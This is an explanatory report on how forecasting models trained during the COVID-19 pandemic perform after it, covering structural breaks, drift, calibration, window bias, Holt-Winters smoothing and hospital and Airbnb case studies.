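# Forecasting models built during a crisis and used after it ends: lessons from COVID-19

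## Forecasts, regimes and structural breaks

Forecasting models use past data to estimate the future. Hospitals use them to plan staff and beds, shops to plan stock, and power companies to plan generation. These models depend on the future resembling the period the data come from in the ways that matter for the forecast. The COVID-19 pandemic upset that condition abruptly in early 2020, when people stopped travelling, working and seeking care as they had before. Conditions changed again over the following years, as restrictions lifted and habits partly returned. Organisations that built models in between had mostly pandemic data to use. Some kept those models afterwards and had to find out how many of the patterns the models had learned still held.

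### Two kinds of hospital forecast

A volume forecast estimates a total, such as tomorrow's emergency visits or next month's sales. The English health service runs one for its accident and emergency (A&E) departments. According to NHS England's *FDP Product Data Protection Impact Assessment* (2025), the tool uses temperatures, bank holidays and past admissions, totalled by hospital trust and age band, to produce a daily forecast of admissions one to three weeks ahead. Users can compare old forecasts with the actual figures. Planners use the age bands to prepare specific types of bed, such as those on children's wards. Development began in April 2021, during the pandemic. In December 2025, the UK government's *Faster treatments and support for health workers as AI tackles A&E bottlenecks* reported that 170 people a month used the tool across 50 organisations.

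Shops forecast demand in much the same way to decide what to stock, but sales records understate demand whenever a shelf is empty. *Forecasting interrupted time series* (Hyndman and Rostami-Tabar, 2024) describes a common remedy, which is to estimate what would have sold during the gap and forecast from the corrected series.

*Machine learning for real-time aggregated prediction of hospital admission for emergency patients* (King, Farrington and colleagues, 2022) describes a model built at University College London Hospitals that estimates each patient's probability of admission. It uses the patient's age, means of arrival, triage score, vital signs, location in the department and laboratory results as they come back. Bed planners want a count of admissions, and the simplest way to get one is to add the probabilities. Three patients with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, for example, give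 1.5 expected admissions. King and colleagues instead combined the probabilities into a full distribution over the number of admissions and added an allowance for patients who had yet to arrive. They sent the result to the bed planners four times a day, covering the next four and eight hours.

### Regimes, breaks and training windows

A regime is a period in which the process that generates the data stays roughly the same. A structural break is a lasting change in that process, and it separates one regime from the next. Casini and Perron (2018), in *Structural Breaks in Time Series*, give the standard linear form:

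y_t = x_t′β + z_t′δ_j + u_t

Here y_t is the outcome at time t, x_t and z_t are explanatory variables, u_t is noise, and j is the regime number. The coefficients β are the same in every regime, while δ_j changes at each break, so m breaks create m + 1 regimes. Suppose y_t is daily emergency visits. The extra visits on Mondays might belong in β and the general level in δ_j. After a break, the level could then drop by half while Mondays still bring the same number of extra patients. Econometricians usually don't know when the breaks happened and pick the dates that minimize the sum of squared errors. The date the pandemic started was known, but the size of the break was harder to establish because, as *High-dimensional forecasting with known knowns and known unknowns* (2024) points out, a recent break leaves few observations from which to estimate the new coefficients.

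The training window is the stretch of past data to which an analyst fits a model, and its length determines which regimes the model mixes together. *SynForecast* (2026) isolated a closely related effect, the amount of history a method uses, with artificial monthly series of 144 observations. Each series had two versions, identical except for a sudden shift in level in one, and three methods forecast the last 18 months of both. A method that repeats the previous year's values lost accuracy only when the shift fell within the last season. A neural network given only the latest 18 observations was strongly affected by shifts within them but almost unaffected by older ones. An exponential smoothing method fitted to the whole history lost a little accuracy for any shift six or more months back.

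A short estimation window doesn't protect a forecast if the abnormal period fills it, and it can also leave out too much earlier data. *High-dimensional forecasting* cites the financial crisis, when short windows contained none of the earlier turbulence, and concludes that no fully satisfactory procedure for choosing the window seems to exist.

### Covariate drift and concept drift

A structural break can affect an admission model through covariate drift, concept drift or both. Covariate drift is a change in P(X), the distribution of the model's inputs. Duckworth, Chmiel and colleagues (2021), in *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift*, recorded a clear case at Southampton General Hospital, where at the onset of the pandemic fewer people walked in, fewer came with wounds, and the average patient was older. Concept drift is a change in P(Y | X), where Y is the outcome,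 admitted or not. It means that the chance of admission changes for a patient with given characteristics. University College London Hospitals introduced Same Day Emergency Care in December 2020 to avoid unnecessary admissions. After that, a patient might well go home who had the same age, symptoms and test results as someone admitted a year earlier.

Covariate drift, a change in the mix of patients, does not necessarily damage a model. If the model's probabilities are right for every type of patient, its predicted total will adjust correctly to the new mix. But real models are more accurate for some patients than for others, and Duckworth and colleagues warn that the mix can shift towards patients for whom a model predicts poorly. Concept drift is worse, because the relationship the model learned no longer holds. A change in the overall admission rate does not show which kind of drift has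 occurred. Webb, Hyde and colleagues (2015), in *Characterizing Concept Drift*, note that P(Y) can change only if P(X) or P(Y | X) does, and either would be enough. When their model's performance fell in the spring of 2020, Duckworth and colleagues found it difficult to say which kind of drift was responsible.

The literature uses "concept drift" loosely. Webb and colleagues count any change in the joint distribution of X and Y as concept drift and call a change in P(Y | X) "class drift". Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, use "concept drift" for the effect of changing inputs on a model's performance. *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* illustrates concept drift with hospitals whose admissions shifted towards sicker patients while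 milder cases stayed at home, which looks at least as much like covariate drift. The narrow sense, a changed relationship between inputs and outcome, is the useful one because it identifies when the model's parameters are out of date.

### Ranking, counting and percentage error

Discrimination is how well a model ranks cases by risk. It is usually measured by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the share of all possible pairs of one admitted and one discharged patient in which the model gave the admitted patient the higher probability. Random ranking gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. Of the patients a model gives a 30% risk, about 30 in 100 should need a bed. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes the crudest check, calibration-in-the-large,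 which compares the average predicted risk with the overall rate of events.

A model can do perfectly on discrimination and badly on calibration. The six patients below are invented.

| Patient | Admitted? | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 2 | Yes | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 3 | No | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| 4 | No | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| 5 | No | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| 6 | No | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| **Total** | **2** | **2.00** | **4.00** |

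In all eight pairs of an admitted and a discharged patient, both models give the admitted patient the higher probability, so both have an AUROC of 1. But Model B predicts four admissions, when only two occurred. AUROC depends only on the order of the probabilities, so it doesn't change if they all rise but stay in the same order.

Van Calster and colleagues cite a validation of two scores for ten-year cardiovascular risk in two million British patients. The scores had similar AUROCs, 0.771 and 0.776, but the one with the higher AUROC overestimated risk. At the usual 20% threshold, it would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, while the well-calibrated score would have selected 110.

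Bed error is the difference between the predicted and actual number of admissions, so it expresses miscalibration in units a hospital can use. Studies average it in different ways. Williams and colleagues compare the sum of each day's probabilities with that day's admissions, then average the daily differences over a quarter. On data from their training period, the average was 0.04 beds. Chance alone moves a hospital's daily admissions by more than that, so over-predictions on some days must have cancelled under-predictions on others. King and colleagues averaged absolute differences to prevent this cancelling, and their error before the pandemic was 4.0 admissions over an eight-hour window. The two kinds of figure are not directly comparable, because a signed average shows whether a model persistently over-predicts or under-predicts, while an absolute average shows the size of its typical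 error.

For volume forecasts the common measure is the mean absolute percentage error, or MAPE. With A_t for the actual value, F_t for the forecast and n for the number of periods,

MAPE = (100 / n) × Σ |A_t − F_t| / A_t

A forecast of 110 visits on a day with 100 is off by 10%, and whether that is good enough depends on what the forecast is for. *Regional differences in the utilisation of antenatal care*, a study of Nigerian maternity services, follows a convention that counts forecasts with errors of up to 10% as highly accurate. In *The Accuracy of Predictive Analytics in Forecasting Emergency Department Volume*, Napoli, Smith-Shain and colleagues (2023) consider errors of 5 to 9% unacceptable for a hospital's financial and logistical planning.

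MAPE is also asymmetric, which matters when demand collapses and recovers. Duckworth and colleagues cite a 57% fall in UK emergency attendances in April 2020, so that 43 patients came for every 100 a year earlier. A forecast of 100 would have been 133% too high. If attendances then recovered to 100 and the forecast stayed at 43, the error would be 57%. Both forecasts miss by 57 patients, but the percentages make the pre-pandemic model in the slump look more than twice as bad as the slump-trained model in the recovery.

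### A sudden start and an uneven end

*Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) lists the pandemic as an example of sudden drift, in which a new pattern replaces the old one at a precise moment. The start of the pandemic fits that description. In one healthcare system, *Respiratory Illness-related Emergency Visits Among Children, COVID-19 and Beyond* counted 3,076 such visits in March 2020 and 274 in April. But visits recovered slowly and then overshot their earlier level, peaking at 10,638 in November 2022, and the usual seasonal pattern resumed only that year.

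The pandemic caused at least two breaks, and the second has no agreed date. At University College London Hospitals, attendances had returned to their pre-pandemic level by mid-2021, but the department was becoming slower to admit patients and several of their routes through it had changed. Napoli and colleagues, who studied four emergency departments in one US region, start their post-pandemic period in March 2022. Western Australia had its first major wave in the first quarter of 2022. Hyndman and Rostami-Tabar observe that an analyst who treats the disrupted months as missing must judge when normality resumes, and the answer can differ between series from the same hospital.

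The end of the disruption does not imply a return to what came before, either. *Does Calm Always Follow the Storm?* followed emergency visits in northern Italy from 2019 to 2023. Visits by children under 15 halved in 2020, and those by people over 80 fell by 24%. By 2023, children's visits had recovered to 94% of their 2019 number, and visits by the over-80s had reached 105%. Visits across all four age groups came to about 98% of the 2019 total, which someone forecasting volume might reasonably call normal. But a model predicting admissions would have been applied to a changed population. Between 2019 and 2023, the share of visits ending in discharge fell from 81.6% to 78.4% and the share ending in admission fell from 11.9% to 11.4%, so more visits were ending in some other way.

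In Casini and Perron's notation, two breaks make three regimes, with coefficients δ₁, δ₂ and δ₃. A return to normal is the special case δ₃ = δ₁. Analysts can impose that restriction, which makes their estimates more precise if it is true, but they need separate evidence that it is.

### Training era and use era

A study can show different things about a model depending on which regime the model was trained on and which regime it had to predict. Four pairings of training and prediction regimes cover most of the pandemic literature.

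| Pairing | Question it answers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Before to during | How does an established model cope with the onset? | Duckworth and colleagues: attendances from April 2019, tested up to April 2020 |
| Before to after | Does a pre-crisis model become usable again? | Williams and colleagues: model fitted to 2016–17, in its 2023 quarters |
| During to after | Does a crisis-built model survive the end of the crisis? | A staffing projection based on visits in 2020 |
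| Mixed to after | Does adding newer data to old repair the model? | Williams and colleagues: versions retrained on all data to date, in 2023 |

This report concerns the during-to-after case, in which a model is built during a crisis and used after it ends. The staffing projection in the table comes from *Post-Pandemic Evaluation of Emergency Medicine Workforce Stability*, which acknowledges that its 2020 baseline probably understated the need for emergency physicians. Direct tests of the during-to-after case are less common than the size of the problem would suggest, and many studies that seem relevant test something else. Duckworth and colleagues measured how the pandemic's onset affected a model built beforehand, which doesn't show how a model trained in the spring of 2020 would perform in 2023. King and colleagues did train models on pandemic visits, but their test days also fell before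 the end of July 2021, so their results only describe models used during the same crisis.

Sometimes one reported figure covers several pairings of training and test conditions. Napoli and colleagues forecast each month from the preceding 12 or 24 months and report a single average error for March 2022 to April 2023. If those windows rolled forward month by month, both contained only pandemic data at the start of the period. By the end, the 12-month window contained none, while the 24-month window still contained eleven months of it.

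The dates of a model's training and test data therefore matter as much as its accuracy figure. Some studies pool every year and pick test patients at random, so the training and test data cover the same years. Zhou, Chen and Lipton (2023), in *Evaluating Model Performance in Medical Datasets Over Time*, used six medical data sources to compare that practice with training only on data available at each date. The random split mostly gave a higher AUROC than any model a hospital could have deployed by then. They also found that none of the 23 papers at a 2022 conference on machine learning for health had taken time into account in its evaluation.

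## How a crisis-trained model goes wrong when the crisis ends

A model trained during the pandemic could fail afterwards for any of four reasons: its training window still included pandemic data, its structure relied on an assumption that was no longer true, people had settled into new habits, or its inputs had stopped arriving or changed meaning. A model can have several of these problems at once, but each needs a different repair and produces a different pattern of error.

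### The window still holds crisis data

The simplest volume forecast is a moving average, which predicts the coming month from the mean of the last W months. Suppose that all W months fall within the crisis, when demand was at level C, and that demand then jumps to a new level N. After m months, with m no larger than W, the window contains m months at the new level and W − m months at the crisis level. The forecast is

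F = [(W − m) × C + m × N] / W

and subtracting the true level N gives the bias:

F − N = (1 − m/W) × (C − N)

The bias starts as the full gap between the crisis and post-crisis levels and shrinks linearly to zero as the crisis months leave the window. For example, a hypothetical emergency department saw 70 patients a day during the crisis and sees 95 afterwards, and its model uses a 24-month window. Six months after the crisis the forecast is 76.25, and after a year it is 82.5. The error first falls below 5%, the bottom of the range that Napoli and colleagues consider unacceptable, in the twentieth month.

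If the crisis was shorter than the window, the bias can stay constant for a while before it starts to shrink. Suppose the crisis lasted only 12 months and visits were at 95 a day both before and after it. In the first year after the crisis, each new month replaces a pre-crisis month in the window, so all twelve crisis months remain and the forecast stays at 82.5. The forecast starts to improve only in the second year, and by then an analyst might well have concluded that the fault was permanent.

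Each month, exponential smoothing moves its estimate of the level a fraction α of the way towards the latest observation, leaving a fraction 1 − α of the gap. If the estimate had settled at C by the end of the crisis, the bias after m months is (1 − α)^m × (C − N). The table below uses α = 0.08, which makes the method exactly as sensitive to random monthly noise as a 24-month average.

| Months after the crisis | 24-month moving average | Exponential smoothing, α = 0.08 | True level |
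|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.0 | 70.0 | 95 |
| 6 | 76.3 | 79.8 | 95 |
| 12 | 82.5 | 85.8 | 95 |
| 18 | 88.8 | 89.4 | 95 |
| 24 | 95.0 | 91.6 | 95 |

Exponential smoothing is more accurate for the first 19 months. After that the moving average is more accurate, because it no longer includes any crisis data, while exponential smoothing still gives that data a little weight. Raising α to 0.2 would cut the bias after six months from 15 visits to under 7, but the forecast would also react more to an ordinary busy month. Both calculations assume monthly updates. If the hospital updates its model once a year, the bias from the last update remains until the next one.

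A much smaller shock can cause the same problem in the opposite direction. At Airbnb, the home-rental platform, a large event once brought a wave of bookings to one market in a single quarter, and the forecasting team refitted its model early. Katz reports in *How we knew COVID was over* that the next two forecasts were too high and that the model settled only after the event had left the training window.

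Crisis data also distort estimates of seasonality, and this error is harder to spot. Suppose a model forecasts April from the average of the last three Aprils, and a lockdown cut visits by 60 a day in one of them. The forecast for next April will be 20 visits a day too low, but forecasts for the other eleven months may be fine, so someone checking the model in March might find nothing wrong. A long crisis can also remove the usual seasonal pattern from the data. In places where children's respiratory emergency visits did not return to their usual pattern until 2022, a model fitted to 2020 and 2021 would have had little normal seasonality to learn from.

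### An assumption outlives its cause

An assumption built into a model's structure during a crisis stays there even after the crisis data has dropped out of a moving window. Katz, who leads finance data science at Airbnb, describes one that lasted well beyond the pandemic. During the worst of the disruption, the timing of guests' cancellations shifted as it never had before, and the company's model incorporated the new pattern. Guests' behaviour then returned to normal, but the assumption stayed. The team kept refitting the model and saw no problem in any of the refits. Eventually the forecast had erred in the same direction for so long that someone investigated, found the old assumption and respecified the model to remove it.

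A refitted model can appear to fit well even when one of its assumptions is false, because other parameters can absorb the error. Suppose a platform forecasts completed stays as 80% of bookings plus a constant. It chose the 80% during the crisis, when a fifth of guests cancelled, and re-estimates only the constant each quarter. Cancellations have since fallen to 10%, so the constant rises to make up for the stays that the 80% leaves out.

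| Quarter | Bookings | Actual stays | Constant from last refit | Forecast | Error | Constant after refit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 900 | – | – | – | 100 |
| 2 | 1,200 | 1,080 | 100 | 1,060 | −20 | 120 |
| 3 | 1,400 | 1,260 | 120 | 1,240 | −20 | 140 |

Each refit matches the quarter just ended perfectly, but each new forecast is still 20 stays too low. If bookings stopped growing, the error would disappear, and if they fell, the forecasts would be too high. The assumption would be just as wrong in either case. This kind of fault can therefore go unnoticed for a long time in a stable market.

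Katz treats repeated misses in the same direction as the sign of a structural problem, but a moving average with crisis data in its window also misses in the same direction, possibly for two years. The moving average's error eventually shrinks as new data come in, whereas the error from a false assumption can persist however many times the model is refitted. Katz gives no dates or error sizes for the cancellation case, so the case shows that a closely watched commercial forecast can have this fault, but not how much damage the fault does.

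### The new regime is not the old one

Sometimes an analyst removes the crisis data, restores the old assumptions and still gets a poor forecast, because people have not gone back to their old habits. Airbnb found this with lead time, the number of days between booking and check-in. Katz recalls in *What COVID did to our forecasting models* that booking volumes had largely recovered by late 2021, but the distribution of lead times had not. Airbnb forecasts travel by multiplying bookings by the share it expects to fall in each future period. If those shares are wrong, the forecast puts bookings in the wrong months even when the total is correct.

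Many hotels forecast with the pickup method, which depends on lead times even more directly. They divide the bookings received so far for a date by the share that had usually come in by that point. *Lead Times in Flux* (Katz, Savage and Coles, 2025) describes a hypothetical town with 723 bookings 17 days before a date. A year earlier, 69% of bookings had come in by then, so the method predicts a total of about 1,050. But guests now book later, so only 60% of bookings have come in, and the final total is 1,200. The forecast is 13% too low, even though the median lead time is the same in both years and the mean differs by less than 4%.

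Because averages can miss such a shift, Katz and colleagues compare whole distributions. If p(Δ) is the share of nights that guests booked Δ days ahead in one period, and q(Δ) is the share in another, the normalized L1 distance is

D = ½ × Σ |p(Δ) − q(Δ)|

summed over lead times from 0 to 365 days. D is the share of nights that would have to move to a different lead time to turn one distribution into the other, so it runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap. Suppose guests used to book 50% of nights less than a month ahead, 30% one to three months ahead and 20% earlier than that. If the shares became 40%, 30% and 30%, D would be ½ × (0.1 + 0 + 0.1) = 0.1. The measure ignores how far the nights move. A shift from 10 days ahead to 11 counts as much as a shift from 10 to 300.

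D also limits the pickup method's error. Moving a share D of the nights changes the proportion booked by any given day by at most D, so the relative error cannot exceed D divided by the historical proportion. With D = 0.15 and a historical proportion of 60%, the error is at most 25%. Katz and colleagues publish a bound that shrinks as the date approaches, but it assumes that the difference is spread evenly across lead times, which may not be true of a real shift.

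They applied the measure to Airbnb bookings in four US cities, comparing each month with the same month of 2018. These are the yearly averages for trips to each city.

| Trips to | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austin, domestic | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Boston, domestic | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Miami, domestic | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| San Francisco, domestic | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
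| Austin, international | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| Boston, international | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Miami, international | 0.04 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| San Francisco, international | 0.06 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.08 |

The 2019 column shows how much two ordinary years differ. By that standard, domestic trips to Miami had almost returned to their old pattern by 2022, while domestic trips to Boston were further from it than in 2020. The median lead time for domestic trips to Boston rose from 29 days in 2018 to 46 in 2022, while for international trips to Miami it fell from 43 days to 32.

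For international trips to Boston, the median time between booking and trip was 43 days in 2018, 74 in 2020 and 54 in 2022. For 2022, a model fitted to 2020 would have predicted bookings too far ahead of the trip, and one fitted to 2018 would have predicted them too close to it. In structural-break notation, the 2022 parameter (δ₃) differed from those for both 2018 (δ₁) and 2020 (δ₂).

Comparing booking habits with the previous year's can make them look normal again when they are only changing more slowly. For domestic trips to Boston, the average distance from the previous year's habits fell from 0.15 in 2021 to 0.08 in 2022, but the distance from 2018 habits rose from 0.13 to 0.15.

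The company's own post differs somewhat from the paper. It illustrates the change with synthetic data, in which long lead times are still less common in 2022 than before the pandemic. In the real data, the median domestic lead time was longer in 2022 than in 2018 for trips to and from all four cities. The post also reports that international bookings remained further from their baseline than domestic ones in late 2022. The paper's averages for that year support this for trips to Austin and Miami, but not for trips to Boston or San Francisco or from any of the four cities. The post's chart uses January 2019 as its baseline, which may explain part of the discrepancy.

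Booking patterns may have kept changing after 2022, so the years since the pandemic may contain more than one regime. Katz, Needleman and Medina (2026), in *Distributional Fitting and Tail Analysis of Lead-Time Compositions*, measured the daily gap between the lead times of nights and those of revenue in a large North American region from 2019 to 2025. They found five structural breaks, the most their test allowed, and the early ones coincided with COVID disruption.

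### Inputs vanish or change meaning

Many epidemic forecasts used counts of reported COVID cases, which depended on the share of infected people who took a test that the authorities knew about. That share changed long before the counts stopped. *Use of At-Home COVID-19 Tests* found that the share of US adults with COVID-like illness who used a home test rose from 5.7% when the Delta variant dominated to 20.1% under Omicron, in a survey that ended in March 2022. Public health officials did not receive most of those results. *Expansion of wastewater-based disease surveillance to improve health equity* compared reported cases with the amount of virus in sewage in three counties of California's Central Valley. Between one wave and the next, the average ratio of cases to wastewater signal fell from 4.7 to 0.8. The study suggests that this may have happened because people tested at home or were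 less inclined to get tested, though changes in how much virus infected people shed could also have contributed.

If the illness had stayed equally severe, a model that had learned a fixed number of admissions per reported case would have forecast about a sixth of the right number after a fall of that size. But immunity and new variants were changing severity too. *Assessing the utility of COVID-19 case reports as a leading indicator* (Reich, Wang and colleagues, 2023) found more reported cases per admission in California and Massachusetts after June 2021 than before, the opposite of what under-reporting alone would produce. So the direction of the error depended on whether reporting or severity had changed more at the time.

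Reich and colleagues also tested whether case counts improved forecasts of hospital admissions. They built models that predicted daily COVID admissions up to 28 days ahead, some using only past admissions and others adding case counts. They chose the best versions based on forecasts from December 2020 to June 2021, then tested them on the following year. Adding case counts by report date made little difference. Adding counts by test date helped in many weeks but lowered overall accuracy because of very large errors around the Omicron peak. On 3 January 2022, the Massachusetts model with test-date cases predicted 1,559 admissions for 31 January, while the model without cases predicted 441. The actual number was 198. All the models used final, corrected data, so case counts would probably have helped even less in real time.

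Models can also fail because the reporting schedule changes. Massachusetts began reporting zero cases for weekends and holidays in July 2021, and California did the same in April 2022. Such zeros had been very rare in the period used to choose the models, and models that had performed well in that period became substantially worse. Reich and colleagues noticed the zeros, smoothed the counts and reran the selection, which would not have happened if the models had been running without supervision. Their published results describe the repaired versions.

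In England, free rapid tests for everyone ended on 1 April 2022. Mellor, Overton and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the leading indicators of hospital admissions from COVID-19 across successive waves*, looked for signals that rose before admissions at 121 hospital trusts during three Omicron waves. They excluded laboratory PCR tests because policy changes had altered who could get one. Google searches and contacts with NHS 111, the health service's advice line, led admissions by 5 to 20 days in most places. Rapid test results led admissions inconsistently, and the lead in symptom reports from the ZOE app shrank between the first wave and the second, probably because fewer people were using it. Mellor and colleagues warned that an indicator that worked in one wave may not work in the next, and expected some signals to weaken as public attention moved away from COVID.

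Longer-range forecasts had to include assumptions about testing policy. *A 12-month projection to September 2022 of the COVID-19 epidemic* compared a UK projection with what happened and found that it had overestimated the number of tests by 24% because free rapid tests ended. The projection had also underestimated admissions by 31%, but the arrival of Omicron and the end of restrictions during that year are likelier causes than the loss of tests.

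In the United States, the data disappeared in stages. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) stopped publishing case forecasts in February 2022 and death forecasts in March 2023, according to its *COVID-19 Forecasting and Mathematical Modeling*. Columbia University's Shaman Lab also ended its weekly case projections in March 2023. The university's *shutting down our covid 19 data visualization and mapping tools* (2023) explains that nobody was systematically collecting the necessary data any more.

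The federal public health emergency expired on 11 May 2023, ending some of the government's authority to collect data. *COVID-19 Surveillance After Expiration of the Public Health Emergency Declaration* (Silk, Scobie and colleagues, 2023) describes the consequences. Laboratories no longer had to report negative results, so CDC could no longer use their reports to calculate the national percentage of positive tests and turned to a smaller network of volunteer laboratories. CDC also stopped compiling national case counts, which had become less representative as people tested less or tested at home. The number of PCR-type tests reported by laboratories fell from about 17.4 million a week in January 2022 to below 1 million by late April 2023. Hospital admissions became the main indicator, reported weekly instead of daily.

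A year later that requirement lapsed too, and hospital reporting became voluntary from 1 May 2024 (CDC, *COVID-19 Hospital Data Reporting*). The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which had combined forecasts from dozens of teams, stopped accepting submissions the same day, though CDC attributed the pause to infrastructure updates. Most hospitals had to resume weekly reports in the week of 3 November 2024 (Kansas Hospital Association, *Hospital Respiratory Data Reporting Requirement Begins Next Week*, 2024).

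Losing admissions data is more serious than losing case counts. Reich and colleagues' results suggest that admissions forecasts could omit case counts with little loss of accuracy, although their test ended in May 2022, before most of these changes. But admissions were the outcome the models predicted, so if hospitals stop reporting them, forecasters cannot update the models or measure how inaccurate they have become.

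Wastewater data remained available, but forecasters could not simply substitute it for case counts and keep the old coefficients. *Use of Wastewater Metrics to Track COVID-19 in the US* found that virus levels in sewage tracked reported cases closely across US counties in early 2022 and less closely over the next two quarters. Their association with hospital admissions also weakened. The study suggests that immunity or milder variants may have reduced severe illness, or that hospitals may have cut back on routine testing of admitted patients. Less testing would have changed what the count of COVID admissions measured.

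## Forecasts of visits, sales and electricity demand across the pandemic

Many volume forecasts use only the past values of the series they predict. They kept running while other data sources disappeared, so researchers can compare their accuracy before, during and after the pandemic. A study of four American emergency departments comes closest to directly testing volume forecasts trained during the crisis. It used exponential smoothing with trend and seasonal components.

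### How Holt-Winters produces a forecast

The Holt-Winters method, also called triple exponential smoothing, splits a series into a level, a trend and a seasonal pattern and updates all three whenever a new figure arrives. In its additive form for monthly data, with A_t for the actual number of visits in month t, the steps are:

1. Level: L_t = α(A_t − S_{t−12}) + (1 − α)(L_{t−1} + T_{t−1})
2. Trend: T_t = β(L_t − L_{t−1}) + (1 − β)T_{t−1}
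3. Season: S_t = γ(A_t − L_t) + (1 − γ)S_{t−12}
4. Forecast for h months ahead, up to a year: F_{t+h} = L_t + hT_t + S_{t+h−12}

The first step removes the month's usual seasonal effect from the new figure and averages the result with the expected level. The second compares the new level with the old one to update the monthly growth. The third updates the seasonal effect for that calendar month only. The constants α, β and γ lie between 0 and 1, and higher values give more weight to the latest month.

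Suppose a department sees 3,000 visits every month, with no trend or season, until a lockdown in April cuts them to 1,500. With α = 0.3, β = 0.1 and γ = 0.2, the level falls to 2,550, the trend becomes −45 a month and the seasonal effect for April becomes −210. The forecast is 2,505 for May and 2,280 for October. The equations treat the drop partly as a new level, partly as a continuing decline and partly as a seasonal effect that recurs every April.

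These three errors fade at different speeds because the model corrects its level and trend every month but its seasonal effect for April only once a year. Even if visits return to 3,000 and the level recovers fully, the next April forecast will be 210 too low and the one after that about 180 too low. An analyst can remove this error sooner by limiting the training window so that the bad April drops out.

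### Four American emergency departments

Napoli and colleagues forecast monthly visits at three adult departments and one children's department, which together had about 250,000 visits a year. The error, averaged over all methods and departments, was 3.88% before the pandemic, 15.21% during it and 6.45% afterwards. The table gives the averages for the three adult departments.

| Method | Run-up | March 2018 – January 2020 | February 2020 – February 2022 | March 2022 – April 2023 |
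|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple smoothing, no season | 24 months | 5.01% | 12.99% | 5.57% |
| Excel's seasonal smoothing | 24 months | 2.18% | 16.69% | 4.26% |
| Holt-Winters | 12 months | 2.36% | 8.92% | 4.11% |
| Holt-Winters | 24 months | 2.59% | 8.93% | 3.98% |

Excel's built-in forecasting method was the most accurate in the adult departments before the pandemic and the least accurate during it. Past accuracy was therefore a poor guide to which method would be most accurate once the pandemic began.

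Forecasts for the children's department were much less accurate than the others, with errors of 6.42%, 25.18% and 12.34% in the three periods. This department accounts for more than half of the rise in the overall average error between the first period and the last. Without it, the average rose only from 3.03% to 4.48%. The adult departments' forecasts had therefore recovered most of their accuracy by 2022–23, while the children's error was still nearly twice its first-period level. Elsewhere in the United States, children's respiratory visits rose above their earlier level in late 2022, and a similar surge may have made these forecasts less accurate.

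Across all four departments, the 12-month version of Holt-Winters was the most accurate before the pandemic, with an error of 3.18%, and the 24-month version was the most accurate afterwards, with an error of 5.91%. Napoli and colleagues do not list which months of data each forecast used. If the windows moved forward with each forecast, crisis data made up 46% of the data used for the fourteen post-pandemic forecasts in the 12-month version and 73% in the 24-month version.

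The version with more crisis data did slightly better after the crisis, possibly because a 24-month run-up contains every calendar month twice, which makes its seasonal estimates less sensitive to a single wave of infection. But the gap in the adult departments was only 0.13 percentage points, and it came from one hospital. The longer run-up was clearly better at the largest department, made almost no difference at the second and was worse at the third. This evidence is too limited to support a general rule about how long the run-up should be.

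The return towards normal is also hard to measure, because it is unclear where the pre-pandemic errors came from. The study describes data beginning in March 2018, so a forecast with 24 months of earlier data could not have used that series before March 2020. The pre-pandemic errors must therefore come from older data that the paper does not describe, from forecasts based on less than 24 months of data, or from months that were used to fit the models. In the last two cases, they would not be directly comparable with the later figures.

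The study reports only average errors for each period, so readers can't tell whether the forecasts started too low in the spring of 2022 and improved as the pandemic months dropped out. Checking this would require the error for each month, with its sign.

### An old model in Mallorca and a rolling one in Florida

Crisafulli, del Río Mangada and colleagues (2026) left the pandemic out of *Forecasting emergency department visits in the reference hospital of the Balearic Islands*, their study of the islands' largest public hospital. They trained random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, on visits from December 2015 to February 2018. Their preferred version used the calendar and the numbers of residents and tourists, but no recent visit counts. They tested it on the last year before the pandemic and then, without retraining, on 2022.

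Their measure is the symmetric percentage error, which divides each error by the average of the forecast and the actual figure. This avoids the asymmetry of MAPE in a slump, because a forecast of 100 when 43 patients come and a forecast of 43 when 100 come both score 80%.

| Visits predicted | March 2019 – February 2020 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Morning shift | 9.03% | 14.86% |
| Afternoon shift | 10.29% | 15.82% |
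| Night shift | 12.08% | 15.31% |
| Ages 15–54, daily | 8.91% | 12.25% |
| Ages 55–74, daily | 10.37% | 15.27% |
| Ages 75 and over, daily | 14.15% | 19.85% |

On the morning shift, the average forecast error rose from about 15 patients to 24. Crisafulli and colleagues conclude that accuracy worsened considerably except on the night shift, but the night shift's error also rose by more than three points, well beyond the sampling uncertainty they report.

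They attribute the decline to lasting effects of the pandemic, which probably explain some of it. But the model was nearly four years old by the start of 2022, and visits to the hospital had been growing steadily. A random forest predicts by averaging outcomes from its training data, so it cannot forecast more visits than the highest number in that data. Its errors would probably have grown by 2022 even without a pandemic. Comparing the results with those from a hospital or period that had four years of ordinary growth would help separate the two effects.

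This tests a model trained before the pandemic on data from after it. Crisafulli and colleagues also had a seasonal time-series model that learned from the preceding 365 days, but they did not run it on 2022 because those 365 days fell in the pandemic. Doing so would have directly tested a crisis-trained model, and their data would have allowed it.

A longer study by Huang, Okonkwo and colleagues (2026), *Machine Learning Versus Traditional Statistical Models for Emergency Department Volume Forecasting*, kept the pandemic data. It used daily visits to a Florida emergency department from March 2017 to December 2025. Five methods each used the previous 365 days to forecast the next seven, moving forward a week at a time.

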